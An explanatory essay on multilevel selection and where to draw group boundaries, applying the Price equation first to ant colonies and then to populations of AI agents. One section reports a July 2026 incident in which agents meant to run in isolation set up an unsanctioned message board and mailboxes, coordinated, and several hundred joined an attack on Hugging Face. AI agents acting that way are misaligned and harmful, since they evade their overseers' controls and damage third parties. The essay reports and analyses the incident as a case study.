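The results are compatible because a group's offspring per member equal its number of daughter groups, times their average size, divided by its own size. This gives 1 × 12 / 4 = 3 for A and 2 × 4 / 4 = 2 for B. If all groups were the same size, the two counts would agree. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, likewise notes that they disagree when group size varies.

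Suppose instead that all 20 offspring mix and settle at random in five groups of four. On average, each new group has 2.4 members from A and 1.6 from B, and none is the daughter of either. Crediting A with 60% of each new group, or three groups in total, and B with the other two only repeats the count of individuals, because 3 and 2 are also the numbers of offspring per member. Counting daughter groups adds information only if groups stay separate while they reproduce.

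Group boundaries matter even more in MLS2 than in the Price split. MLS2 counts groups, so even the total change depends on the boundaries, which is not true of the Price split. If B's two daughter groups live close together, a second observer might count them as one. A and B would then have one daughter each, and the share of helper groups would stay at a half. A third observer might count B's daughters as two groups but divide A's twelve offspring into three groups of four, which would raise the share to three-fifths.

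### Ants that split up for the summer

Colonies of the forest ant *Myrmica punctiventris* divide into nests for part of the year, and either the colony or the nest could reasonably be the unit of selection. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded research, a colony emerges in spring as one group and then divides among several nests, some of which have no queen. The nests function independently during the summer and rejoin in autumn to spend the winter together.

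*Complex colony structure in social insects. II. Reproduction, queen-worker conflict* (Banschbach and Herbers 1996) compared an ant population in Vermont with one in New York. Each Vermont colony had a single queen who had mated once, and the population showed no sign of inbreeding or genetic subdivision. Some New York colonies had several queens, and that population showed both inbreeding and genetic differences over short distances. The Vermont ants put much more energy than the New York ants into raising young queens and males. They gave males 25% of this investment in two consecutive years, whereas the investment in New York was extremely male-biased.

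The 25% figure bears on a conflict between workers and their mother. Male ants develop from unfertilised eggs, so the daughters of a once-mated queen are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers. Standard theory therefore predicts that workers will favour investing three times as much in young queens as in males, while the queen favours equal investment. The Vermont share matches the ratio predicted for workers. From a detailed analysis of this population, Banschbach and Herbers concluded that workers and queens were in conflict over males and that the workers were winning. According to the grant summary, workers can also exploit the division into nests to bias the brood in their own favour.

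Banschbach and Herbers then used contextual analysis to ask whether selection on fertility acted on nests or on whole colonies. In their regression, the nest presumably takes the place of the individual and the colony that of the group. They found that fertility selection acted almost exclusively on nests.

Colonies could still have differed in how well they reproduced. Suppose one colony has nests of 20 and 40 workers, another has nests of 60 and 80, and every nest raises one young queen or male for every ten workers. The first colony then raises 6 and the second raises 14. Contextual analysis finds no colony-level selection, because a nest's own size fully explains its output. The Price split attributes 80% of the covariance between nest size and output to differences between colonies. If the Vermont colonies differed in this way, the conclusion that selection acted on nests would depend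 partly on the choice of method.

The result also concerns only fertility. A colony that spends the winter together may survive or die together, so selection on survival could act on colonies even if selection on fertility acts on nests. A biologist also could not easily count a nest's daughter nests, because next summer's nests all come from the reunited colony, much as new trait groups come from a mating pool. The summer nest is therefore an interaction group, but it is the colony that lasts from year to year.

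Even the colony may be hard to identify over a longer period. DeHeer, Backus and Herbers (2001), in *Sociogenetic responses to ecological variation in the ant Myrmica punctiventris*, compared their results with those of an earlier study and found that the social organisation of the New York ants had changed. Banschbach and Herbers (1999), in *Nest Movements and Population Spatial Structure of the Forest Ant Myrmica punctiventris*, mapped nests through two growing seasons while adding artificial nest sites made from hollow dowels. A single map of nest positions would not have shown which nests belonged to the same colony.

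### Where an ant colony ends

To compare selection on nests with selection on colonies, a biologist has to know which nests make up each colony. Random mistakes would tend to hide an effect of the colony, because a nest's supposed partners would include nests that have nothing to do with it. The problem is widespread, since biologists have found colonies with several nests in at least 166 ant species. Ellis, Procter and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring polydomy*, review three kinds of evidence:

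| Evidence | Two nests count as one colony if | Possible sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | workers or food pass between them | some ants steal food, or surrender it to avoid a fight; tunnels may hide the traffic |
| Spatial | their workers tolerate each other, or the nests cluster together | aggression varies with the season; a patchy habitat also produces clusters |
| Genetic | their workers are closely related or differ little | recently separated colonies may not yet differ; many queens in a nest make relatives hard to recognise |

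Ellis and colleagues draw a hypothetical set of nests in which these methods produce different colonies. They expect much less disagreement in real colonies but give reasons why some should occur. For example, several species are more aggressive in spring, when food is scarce, than in summer. An aggression test could therefore put two nests in separate colonies in May and in the same colony in July, even if the traffic between them had not changed.

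Some results may not divide the nests into separate groups. For example, nest A might not differ genetically from B or C, even though B and C differ from each other. Ellis and colleagues knew of no genetic example, but they cite a similar pattern in aggression tests. The same failure of transitivity prevented overlapping neighbourhoods from forming separate groups, but here it comes from the test for membership.

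Biologists have also disagreed about the meaning of "polydomy", the word for colonies with several nests. According to *Polydomy in ants*, some earlier writers used it for a genealogical group, meaning any set of nests descended from one mother colony, whether or not the nests still exchanged ants. The review reserves it for an ecological group, in which the nests function as one cooperative unit and regularly exchange workers and brood.

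A study of the ant *Formica lugubris* shows that the groups that interact in the wild can differ from the groups that reproduce. Workers of this species walk between nests along visible trails. Procter, Cottrell and colleagues (2016), in *Does cooperation mean kinship between spatially discrete ant nests?*, studied a population of about 3,000 nests covering 10.4 square kilometres of the North York Moors in England. Starting from 40 randomly chosen nests, they found 24 suitable sets of three, each with two nests joined by a trail and a third nearby with no direct or indirect trail to either.

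The researchers sprayed the ants on two nests in each set with different colours of paint and looked for them on all three nests over the next 30 days. In ten sets of smaller nests, they also fed one nest sugar solution containing a rabbit protein and tested 100 ants from each nest for the protein two days later. Workers and food moved only between nests connected by a trail. Preliminary aggression tests were no help because the ants barely fought even with ants from populations tens of kilometres away.

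To compare relatedness, Procter and colleagues sampled ten workers per nest in 20 of the sets. If colonies were family groups, nests joined by a trail should have been more closely related than nests that were not. Relatedness was high in both groups, with no difference between them. The unconnected nests were farther from the nest used for comparison, at 15.8 metres on average against 8.9 metres for the connected ones, so any decline in relatedness with distance would have pushed the results toward the predicted difference. Procter and colleagues suggest that neighbouring nests first stop cooperating and only later diverge genetically.

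In this population, the trails mark group boundaries that do not appear in the genetic data. The trail networks also seem to affect fitness, because nests positioned to receive more food are more likely to grow, reproduce and survive. But new nests form when queens and workers leave a single nest, so the reproducing group is apparently the nest, even though ants interact across the whole network. In *Myrmica punctiventris* the interacting group is the smaller one, because interaction is concentrated in the summer nest while the larger colony persists.

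To find out whether wood ant nests survive better because other nests feed them, a biologist should group the nests by the trails that connect them. Finding out whether food goes mainly to relatives also requires the genetic data. To find out which kinds of nest are spreading, the biologist has to trace each new nest to the one its founders left.

### What each calculation measures

The philosopher Eugene Earnshaw argues that the Price approach is appropriate for MLS2 but not for MLS1. According to *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020), he thinks the central issue is whether "group selection" refers to interaction among group members or to differences in how productive whole groups are.

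There is a good case for his claim. In MLS1, a biologist usually wants to know whether companions affect an individual's fitness, and the Price split can get this wrong, as it does with good eyesight. In MLS2, the biologist wants to know which groups leave more daughter groups. If groups with sharp-eyed members start more new groups, groups of that kind spread, whatever the reason. The covariance between a group's trait and the number of daughter groups it leaves correctly measures this effect.

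However, the Price split is not an MLS2 method, because both of its parts count offspring individuals. For groups A and B, its between-group part is +0.25, although the helper group has fewer daughter groups. An MLS2 analysis has to apply the one-level Price equation to the groups, as in the calculation that gave −0.25. The result can still be misleading about causes, since sharp-eyed groups might have more daughter groups only because they also live in better places.

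Shelton and Michod distinguish two meanings of "individual selection" as well as two of "group selection". They developed their account for volvocine algae, a group of related species that includes both single cells and many-celled colonies. In the simplest colonies, all the cells descend from one recent cell and are nearly identical, so contextual analysis fails, as it does for the shifted pairs in the ring. Shelton and Michod instead compare a cell's fitness in the colony with its counterfactual fitness, the fitness it would have if it lived alone. This comparison resembles the version of Bourrat's split that divides fitness.

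Groups A and B are also uniform, so they can illustrate the method. Suppose that a helper on its own would leave 1 offspring and a non-helper 2. Company then adds 2 offspring for each helper in A and nothing for the non-helpers in B. The following calculations all describe the same births:

| Question | Covariance of the helping trait with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups with more helpers leave more offspring individuals? | group mean fitness (between part of the Price split) | +0.25 |
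| Do helpers leave more offspring than their own group-mates? | fitness within groups (within part) | 0 |
| Do helpers gain more from company than non-helpers do? | fitness in the group minus fitness alone | +0.5 |
| Would helpers leave more offspring if everyone lived alone? | fitness alone | −0.25 |
| Do groups with more helpers found more daughter groups? | number of daughter groups | −0.25 |

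The first two results add up to the total of +0.25, and so do the third and fourth. The fifth uses a different unit, so it belongs to neither sum. "Individual selection" is therefore zero if it means competition inside groups, but it opposes helping if it means the selection that would occur without groups. Shelton and Michod call the second kind global individual selection and argue that the difference is more than a matter of perspective, because one kind can be present when the other is absent.

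Their comparison also shows a weakness in defining groups by fitness effects. In the invented ant colonies with 6 and 14 offspring, no nest affects another, so by that definition the colonies are not groups of nests and there can be no selection between them. If each nest's size slightly affected its partner's output, the colonies would become groups, and the Price split would attribute about 80% of the covariance to group selection, however small the effect. Okasha considers this kind of jump a problem. Comparing each individual's fitness with what it would be alone avoids the jump, because the group part starts at zero and grows with the effect. But this method requires knowing or estimating how each individual would fare alone.

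### Whether MLS1 and MLS2 are separate processes

Okasha holds that MLS1 and MLS2 are different causal processes, each of which either happens or does not. He uses them to describe evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which independent organisms become parts of a larger one. In the first stage, cells begin to cooperate, and a group's fitness is the same whether one counts cells or groups. In the second stage, the two counts are proportional. In the last stage, they are independent, and selection has changed from MLS1 to MLS2.

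Bourrat disagrees, arguing that if a group consists entirely of its members, its long-term success cannot be independent of theirs, even if nobody knows the exact relationship. He writes a group's relative fitness measured in daughter groups as its relative fitness measured in individuals plus a difference. For A this is 0.67 = 1.2 − 0.53, and for B it is 1.33 = 0.8 + 0.53. Substituting this sum into the MLS2 version of the Price equation gives the MLS1 version plus some extra terms. In the example, the covariance of −0.167 across groups is the sum of +0.1 from the count of individuals and −0.267 from the difference.

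Bourrat treats the difference between the two counts as measurement error and concludes that MLS1 and MLS2 are incomplete views of one process. He also assumes that the error is unrelated to individual fitness. In A and B, the error and individual fitness are exactly opposed, because the group with more offspring keeps them all in one group. The algebra holds without his assumption, but it is fair to call the difference "error" only if the two counts agree in the long run.

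Whether they do depends on what happens to large groups. If A's descendants tripled every generation and always stayed together, while B's doubled and each of their groups split in two, after five generations there would be 972 helpers in one group and 128 non-helpers in 32 groups. Helpers would make up 88% of individuals, but their group would be only 3% of all groups. Bourrat gives a similar example and accepts that the counts would then be independent. But the example requires groups that can grow without limit and whose size has no effect on how many daughter groups they leave. He thinks this is implausible for most organisms, though possibly not for species.

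With more realistic limits, the two counts give the same result. If A's group of twelve divides into three groups of four before breeding again, A has three groups to B's two, the same ratio as their numbers of offspring. If each group instead has food for only four breeding adults, A has four descendants in one group and B has eight in two, so B is ahead by both counts. Gardner reaches the same conclusion by weighting offspring by their expected long-term contribution to the population. A mother group's total is then the same whether one adds up its daughter individuals or its daughter groups, and he argues that this abolishes the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2.

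These arguments make it likely that the counts agree in the long run for most organisms, but a biologist with one season's data still does not know which count will predict the outcome. Gardner also finds that in many cases no meaningful covariance between trait and fitness exists for a whole group, because its members belong to classes that cannot be combined, such as the queens, workers and males of an ant colony. Bourrat himself sees practical value in the distinction. Once the cells of a body have specialised, working out how each cell's properties affect the body's success may take too much effort or be impossible, and counting bodies is then the only practical method.

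Bourrat's argument also requires the individuals and the groups to be the same material counted in two ways, and the ants may not meet this condition. Where the two overlap only in part, he accepts that their fitnesses need not have a fixed relationship, and he attributes this to the observer's choice to study different things. Comparing the offspring of a wood ant trail network with the daughter nests of one nest inside it would be a case of partial overlap. Either count could be larger, and the difference would not show whether selection works in one way or two.

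## Drawing groups among AI agents

A wood ant nest and a trail network are both made of ants, whereas an AI agent combines parts of different kinds, and people can copy each part without the others. An agent here means a running language model together with its instructions, memory and tools. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The instructions usually include a system prompt, a text the model reads before every task. The memory consists of notes or files the agent can read and change between tasks, and the tools are other programs it can use, such as a web browser. Thousands of agents can run on the same weights at once and still behave differently because their prompts or memories differ.

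### When selection applies to agents

An agent's offspring are the new agents that someone starts from a copy of its configuration, meaning its weights, prompt, memory and tools. Selection on behaviour requires that configurations differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that some configurations are copied more because of how their agents behave. Many changes among agents don't meet the last condition. If a firm moves all its agents to a cheaper model, their behaviour may change a great deal, but the firm switched because of the price, not because of anything the agents did.

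*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a population that meets all the conditions. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, each answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. When wrong answers cost money, the proportion of correct answers rose from 37% to 94%, averaged over ten runs. When writing cost money, the proportion fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less made more mistakes. The agents received no feedback and had no memory, so these changes could not have come from learning.

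In a third version, two agents chosen at random were replaced each round, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance (P = 0.117), but Pilgrim and colleagues accept that rewording the prompts may itself favour longer and more careful answers. It therefore seems unsafe to assume perfect inheritance for agents whose prompts another model rewrites.

The agents in this market did not affect one another's arithmetic, and each agent's balance depended only on its own answers. But an agent's chance of becoming a parent depended on whether it was among the five highest earners. Each agent is therefore its own group if fitness is measured by money, while the whole market is one group if fitness is measured by number of copies.

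The number of agents competing to be copied can also change which ones win. In a collective-risk game, the players at a table avoid a possible disaster only if their combined contributions meet a target. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) finds that if the population is a single table, selection favours the model that contributes least, since it does better than its tablemates. At a risk of 0.9, tables of models selected this way met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favours a different model at moderate and high risk. This result does not hold if selection is weak or if one of the candidate models is left out, so the population's boundary may not always matter.

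### What agents can share

Suppose the edge of the population is settled. A researcher could still group the agents inside it in at least five ways:

| Agents grouped by | What members have in common | How the grouping can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | messages that all of them can read | some members may ignore the messages |
| Shared memory | notes that one agent writes and another uses | the writer may get nothing back, and the two may never run at the same time |
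| Shared tool | a resource with limited capacity | agents affect one another without exchanging a word |
| Operator | instructions, budget, and often the person who decides what to copy | a common cause can look like mutual influence |
| Model weights | descent and similar behaviour | agents on the same weights may never meet |

Groups formed by a shared tool are the easiest to overlook. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that work for different users but share one online service with limited capacity. If too many use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous and cannot communicate with each other, so a log of their messages would be empty even though each one's success depends on the others.

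Grouping agents by operator can lead to overestimates of group selection. Agents with the same operator may all do well because the operator writes good instructions or pays for more computing time, just as jewelweeds on rich soil may all grow tall without affecting one another. Grouping by operator is still useful for finding out whose agents are multiplying. The same goes for grouping by model weights, since shared weights indicate a common origin more than they indicate that agents work together.

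### Six agents with overlapping contacts

In this invented case, six agents either write notes that help others (trait 1) or don't (trait 0). Agents 1, 2 and 3 work in one thread and agents 4, 5 and 6 in another. Agents 3 and 4 also share a memory. Operators copy the agents that perform well, and the number of copies is

copies = 2 − own trait + helpers among the others in the thread + 1 if the memory partner helps

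| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait (1 = helper) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpers among others in thread | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Helping memory partner | – | – | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Copies | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

There are 16 copies, 5 of them from helpers, so helpers fall from 50% to 31% of the population if each copy behaves like its original. The covariance is 5/6 − 0.5 × 16/6 = −0.5. Suppose also that the three helpers run on one set of weights and the three non-helpers on another. The Price split and contextual analysis then give:

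| Grouping | Price split: between | Price split: within | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} | +0.056 | −0.556 | +0.125 | −0.625 |
| Memory pair {3,4}, others alone | −0.167 | −0.333 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Weights {1,2,4}, {3,5,6} | −0.5 | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Any chain of contact {1–6} | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the Price split, group selection slightly favours helping if the groups are threads and opposes it if they are the memory pair and four single agents. Contextual analysis gives a positive group contribution for both groupings, with a larger one for the memory-pair grouping. That larger estimate depends heavily on comparing agents 3 and 4, the only two with the same group mean and different traits. The whole individual coefficient of −4 is the difference between their 1 and 5 copies. But agent 3 also gets two copies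 from helpers in its thread, which the memory-pair grouping ignores.

Even the small positive figure for the threads is partly due to contact between them. The first thread has more helpers and leaves 9 copies, while the second leaves 7. One of the 9 exists because agent 4, in the second thread, wrote a useful note in the shared memory. Without the memory, the first thread would leave 8 copies and the between-group part would be +0.028, half as large.

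Defining groups by fitness effects does not settle where to draw the boundaries, because even a weak link can merge two groups. The two threads would be separate groups if not for the memory, which accounts for only one copy in sixteen. Because of it, the smallest isolated set is all six agents, which leaves no selection between groups. Most deployed agents probably have a similar link to agents outside their team, if only through a search engine or a code library.

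### One platform grouped in two ways

Researchers have already drawn groups from records of real agents. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected twelve days of its activity, with 20,040 posts, 192,410 comments and 15,083 active accounts. (H. C. W. Price is not the author of the equation.) They linked accounts in two ways and ran the same type of community-detection program on each network:

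| | Accounts that posted in the same forum | Accounts linked by a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Communities found | 79 | 56 |
| Largest community | 7,291 | 1,791 |
| Median community | 4 | 128 |
| Links that cross between communities | 35.2% | 69.6% |

Grouping accounts by forum gives one enormous group and many tiny ones, with most links inside them, while grouping by comments gives medium-sized groups with most links running between them. Some of this difference may arise because the two networks don't cover exactly the same accounts. The forum network also depends on how the researchers processed it. They kept only the strongest tenth of its 32 million links, and they doubled the usual resolution because the usual one gave a few very large communities. When they instead left out every forum with more than 100 members, 804 accounts remained, in 99 communities. They recommend that future work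 try a range of resolutions.

It is also doubtful that either kind of link shows that one agent affected another. Two accounts that post in the same forum may never have read each other. Comments are better evidence, but only 1% of comment links between pairs of accounts went both ways, so the links mostly fail the requirement that group members affect one another. That figure is probably too low, because the data contain at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so an author who answered people under its own post would seem to have ignored them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns that "small-world" structure, in which short chains connect most accounts, can arise in systems that are not social in any meaningful sense.

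A complete record of Moltbook would still miss some of its agents' contacts. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), these agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents, and can be linked to human operators. If an operator decides whether to keep an agent by how well it handles email, what happens on Moltbook may not affect how many copies of the agent exist.

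### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, intending each to work in isolation. Some came to share an unsanctioned message board and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 participants in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts and expect that some errors remain.

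Grouping the agents by assigned run puts each in a group of its own. This matches what OpenAI intended, and someone who had seen only the plan of the experiment would naturally choose it, but it leaves out every contact that made the incident unusual.

Grouping agents by message exchange gives one set of about 1,200 and leaves each remaining agent in a group of its own. The agents in the large set had access to the same board, but most pairs of them never messaged each other directly. METR counts 24,778 messages addressed to particular agents, which could have linked at most 1.7% of the roughly 1.44 million ordered pairs of sender and receiver. Other messages were open to anyone who looked. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams within the large set. There was also a good deal of one-way influence. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that came directly or indirectly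 from a single coordinator, which suggests a true share between 15% and 49%. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though METR thinks this was a small minority of the relevant traffic.

The third possibility is to group agents by whether they joined the attack. This is the grouping that matters for assigning responsibility, but it is useless for studying why agents joined, because joining is then both the trait and the definition of the group. As with the shifted pairs of the ring, no regression could separate an agent's own tendencies from the effect of the other agents in its group.

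The participation rate depends on which agents are counted in the population. If at least 20,000 agents were launched, the 700 that took part were less than 4% of them. They were 58% of the agents that used the board, but many of those agents were not on it at the time of the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

Grouping the agents by weights gives another result. METR's main set of transcripts, found by searching for use of the board, has 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol accounts for about 10% of these transcripts, but METR estimates that it made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol's weights may have made it less likely to join the attack, or its runs may have started or ended at different times.

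None of these groupings yields an estimate of group selection, because the agents had no offspring to count. OpenAI started them in batches, and METR does not report that anyone made more copies of some configurations because of what they did on the board. Notes and habits did pass between agents. One agent handed its research notes to a newcomer with the same task. Another inspected a personal mailbox about seven minutes after a third agent created it, then set up its own in the same way. By 13 July, 19,504 messages had used mailboxes. This is evidence of copying, but showing selection among these habits would require knowing which alternatives agents had seen and whether the successful ones spread because of their effects.

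### Weights, prompts and memories as copied units

If an agent's container reset, its memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. A biologist can usually assume that a parent organism passes on its heritable traits together, but each part of an agent may have its own history.

Model weights have the best-documented lineage. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Most descendants come from fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, or from changes such as storing its weights in a more compact form. One IBM model had 146 descendants in a tree spanning five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct descendants had descendants of their own.

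These families differ from biological ones in a way that matters for the Price equation. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which Laufer and colleagues attribute to fast changes in a consistent direction. They compared labels such as licence, language and task, so the pattern may not hold for behaviour. Still, it is another reason to doubt that copies are like their originals on average.

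Models can also have several parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) includes models that developers made by averaging the weights of two or more others. If the parents come from different families, the merged model belongs to each of them, so families based on weights overlap as neighbourhoods do. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) avoids this by assuming that every model except the first has exactly one parent and that no generation is missing. Those assumptions are reasonable for testing a method on known trees, but much less so for models collected from the internet.

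People also copy settings without copying what the settings produce. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, a model writes a strategy for a game under either a "selfish" or a "collective" instruction, then turns it into code that plays the game. Users who envy another user's results cannot see that user's strategy, so they copy only the choice of model and instruction. They then receive a different strategy that the same model wrote under the same instruction.

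In the six-agent example, the result can depend heavily on which part of an agent is copied. If operators copy whole configurations, the share of agents running on the helpers' weights falls from 50% to 31%. The share with the memory file used by agents 3 and 4 also changes, rising from 33% to 37.5%, because those two agents leave 6 of the 16 copies. If operators instead copy only the prompts and run all the new agents on the non-helpers' weights, helpers disappear, provided that writing notes depends on the weights. Selection accounts for 19 percentage points of that 50-point fall, and the change of weights accounts for the other 31.

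Redrawing the groups does not affect the total change in a trait, but tracking a different copied part of the agents does. A researcher therefore has to specify what is being copied before asking which agents form a group. Agents that share a thread are a sensible group for studying how notes affect performance, but they reproduce as a group only if someone copies the whole team along with its thread.

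No published study appears to have used the Price equation to split selection in a population of language-model agents into within-group and between-group parts. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses the multilevel form of the equation as a framework for firms and the governance of AI, with departments, teams and firms as the levels. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms, including some that divide a population into groups or clone a strong agent to replace a weaker one. In those algorithms the programmer sets the groups, so there is little question about where to draw the boundaries.

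### A regression with one variable per channel

Agents usually leave better records of contact than animals do, and a researcher can use them without choosing a partition. For the six agents, let t be the number of helpers among the others in the thread, and let m be 1 if the agent has a helping memory partner and 0 if not. The regression recovers the rule exactly:

copies = 2 − z + t + m

The covariance of −0.5 then has three parts: −0.25 from the cost of helping, −0.167 from the threads and −0.083 from the memory. The thread and memory parts are negative because non-helpers receive more of the help. Non-helpers have an average of 1.33 helpers in their threads, while helpers have 0.67, and the only agent whose memory partner is a helper is a non-helper.

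The equation has four unknowns, and the six agents have only four different combinations of z, t and m, so it would exactly fit any numbers of copies as long as agents with the same combination had the same number. The estimate for the memory depends entirely on agent 3. A researcher who did not know about the memory and used only z and t would estimate that each helper in the thread adds 1.5 copies instead of 1. That equation would still explain 96% of the variation, so a good fit does not show that the records are complete.

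A larger population would help with the first problem unless the channels always coincide. If every team has one thread and one memory, and all its members use both, then t and m are equal for each agent, and the data cannot show whether help passes through the thread or the memory.

If a researcher also wants a between-group figure, it is safest to choose the groupings before seeing the results and report them all. For the six agents, the between-group part is positive for threads, negative for the memory pair and for weights, and zero for the chain. Reporting only the threads would give readers the impression that selection between groups weakly favours helping. Any significance tests should also account for the number of groupings tried. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted their P values for the twelve tests they reported and used whole runs instead of agents as their cases, because agents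 that share an ancestor are not independent.

### Running agents alone or in new company

The main advantage of agents over organisms is that an experimenter can run them again. An agent's weights, prompt and memory can be restored from a saved copy, with one channel switched off and everything else as it was. For the six agents this would give:

| Channels left on | Copies of agents 1 to 6 | Covariance |
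|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | −0.25 |
| Memory only | 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 2 | −0.333 |
| Threads only | 2, 2, 4, 1, 3, 3 | −0.417 |
| Both | 2, 2, 5, 1, 3, 3 | −0.5 |

The differences between rows match the parts from the regression, but they do not depend on finding the right equation. They would also show whether the channels' effects are additive. If notes in the memory were useful only to agents that had read the thread, the memory would make a difference in the fourth row but not in the second.

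Switching off a channel shows its total contribution. To find each agent's contribution, the experimenter can change one agent's trait at a time, as with the individuals in the ring. If agent 4 stopped writing notes, it would gain one copy and agents 3, 5 and 6 would each lose one. Language models usually give varying answers to the same question, so the experimenter needs to repeat each change. If the number of copies has a standard deviation of 1 between runs, 32 runs with agent 4's notes and 32 without would measure an effect of one copy with a standard error of 0.25. Running the agents 64 times takes computing time, whereas a biologist would need 64 populations for the same test.

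Some of the difficulties of isolating organisms remain. An agent whose memory contains its companions' notes is not isolated, so the experimenter needs a copy saved before they met. Websites and other agents may have changed since the original run. The model may also be unavailable. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the internal research model and METR could not query it. A rerun produces answers and scores, but the number of copies depends on people who may not make the same choices again. Pilgrim and colleagues could measure copies directly because they had written the market's rules.

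Experimenters can also move agents between threads. There are ten ways to divide the six agents into two threads of three. In nine of them, one thread has two helpers and the other has one, and the helpers' share falls to 31% regardless of which agents are in which thread. In the tenth, all three helpers are in the same thread, and their share rises to 56%. Reassigning agents at random would therefore show that helpers usually lose share under this rule, and the one exception would show that they lose it because of how they are distributed.

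Willis and colleagues did this on a much larger scale, simulating 512 users whose agents met in random groups of 4 or 64. Each agent played in four groups before users compared results and copied one another. In the larger groups, selfish settings took over and total payoffs were low. One of their games shows why size matters. A contributor gives up 1 unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. The contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Random groups of 64 are also much more alike than random groups of 4, which leaves less variation for selection between groups to act on.

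Estimates of selection between groups also depend on how many games agents play before people decide which ones to copy. Willis and colleagues point out that when agents play only a few games, some do well because of which agents they happened to be grouped with, and that selection between groups acts on this variation. An agent that plays four games has been in only four groups, while one that plays hundreds has been grouped with nearly everyone, so its score approaches what it would earn against the population as a whole. The same agents, playing the same game in groups of the same size, could therefore show strong selection between groups after a few games and almost none after many.
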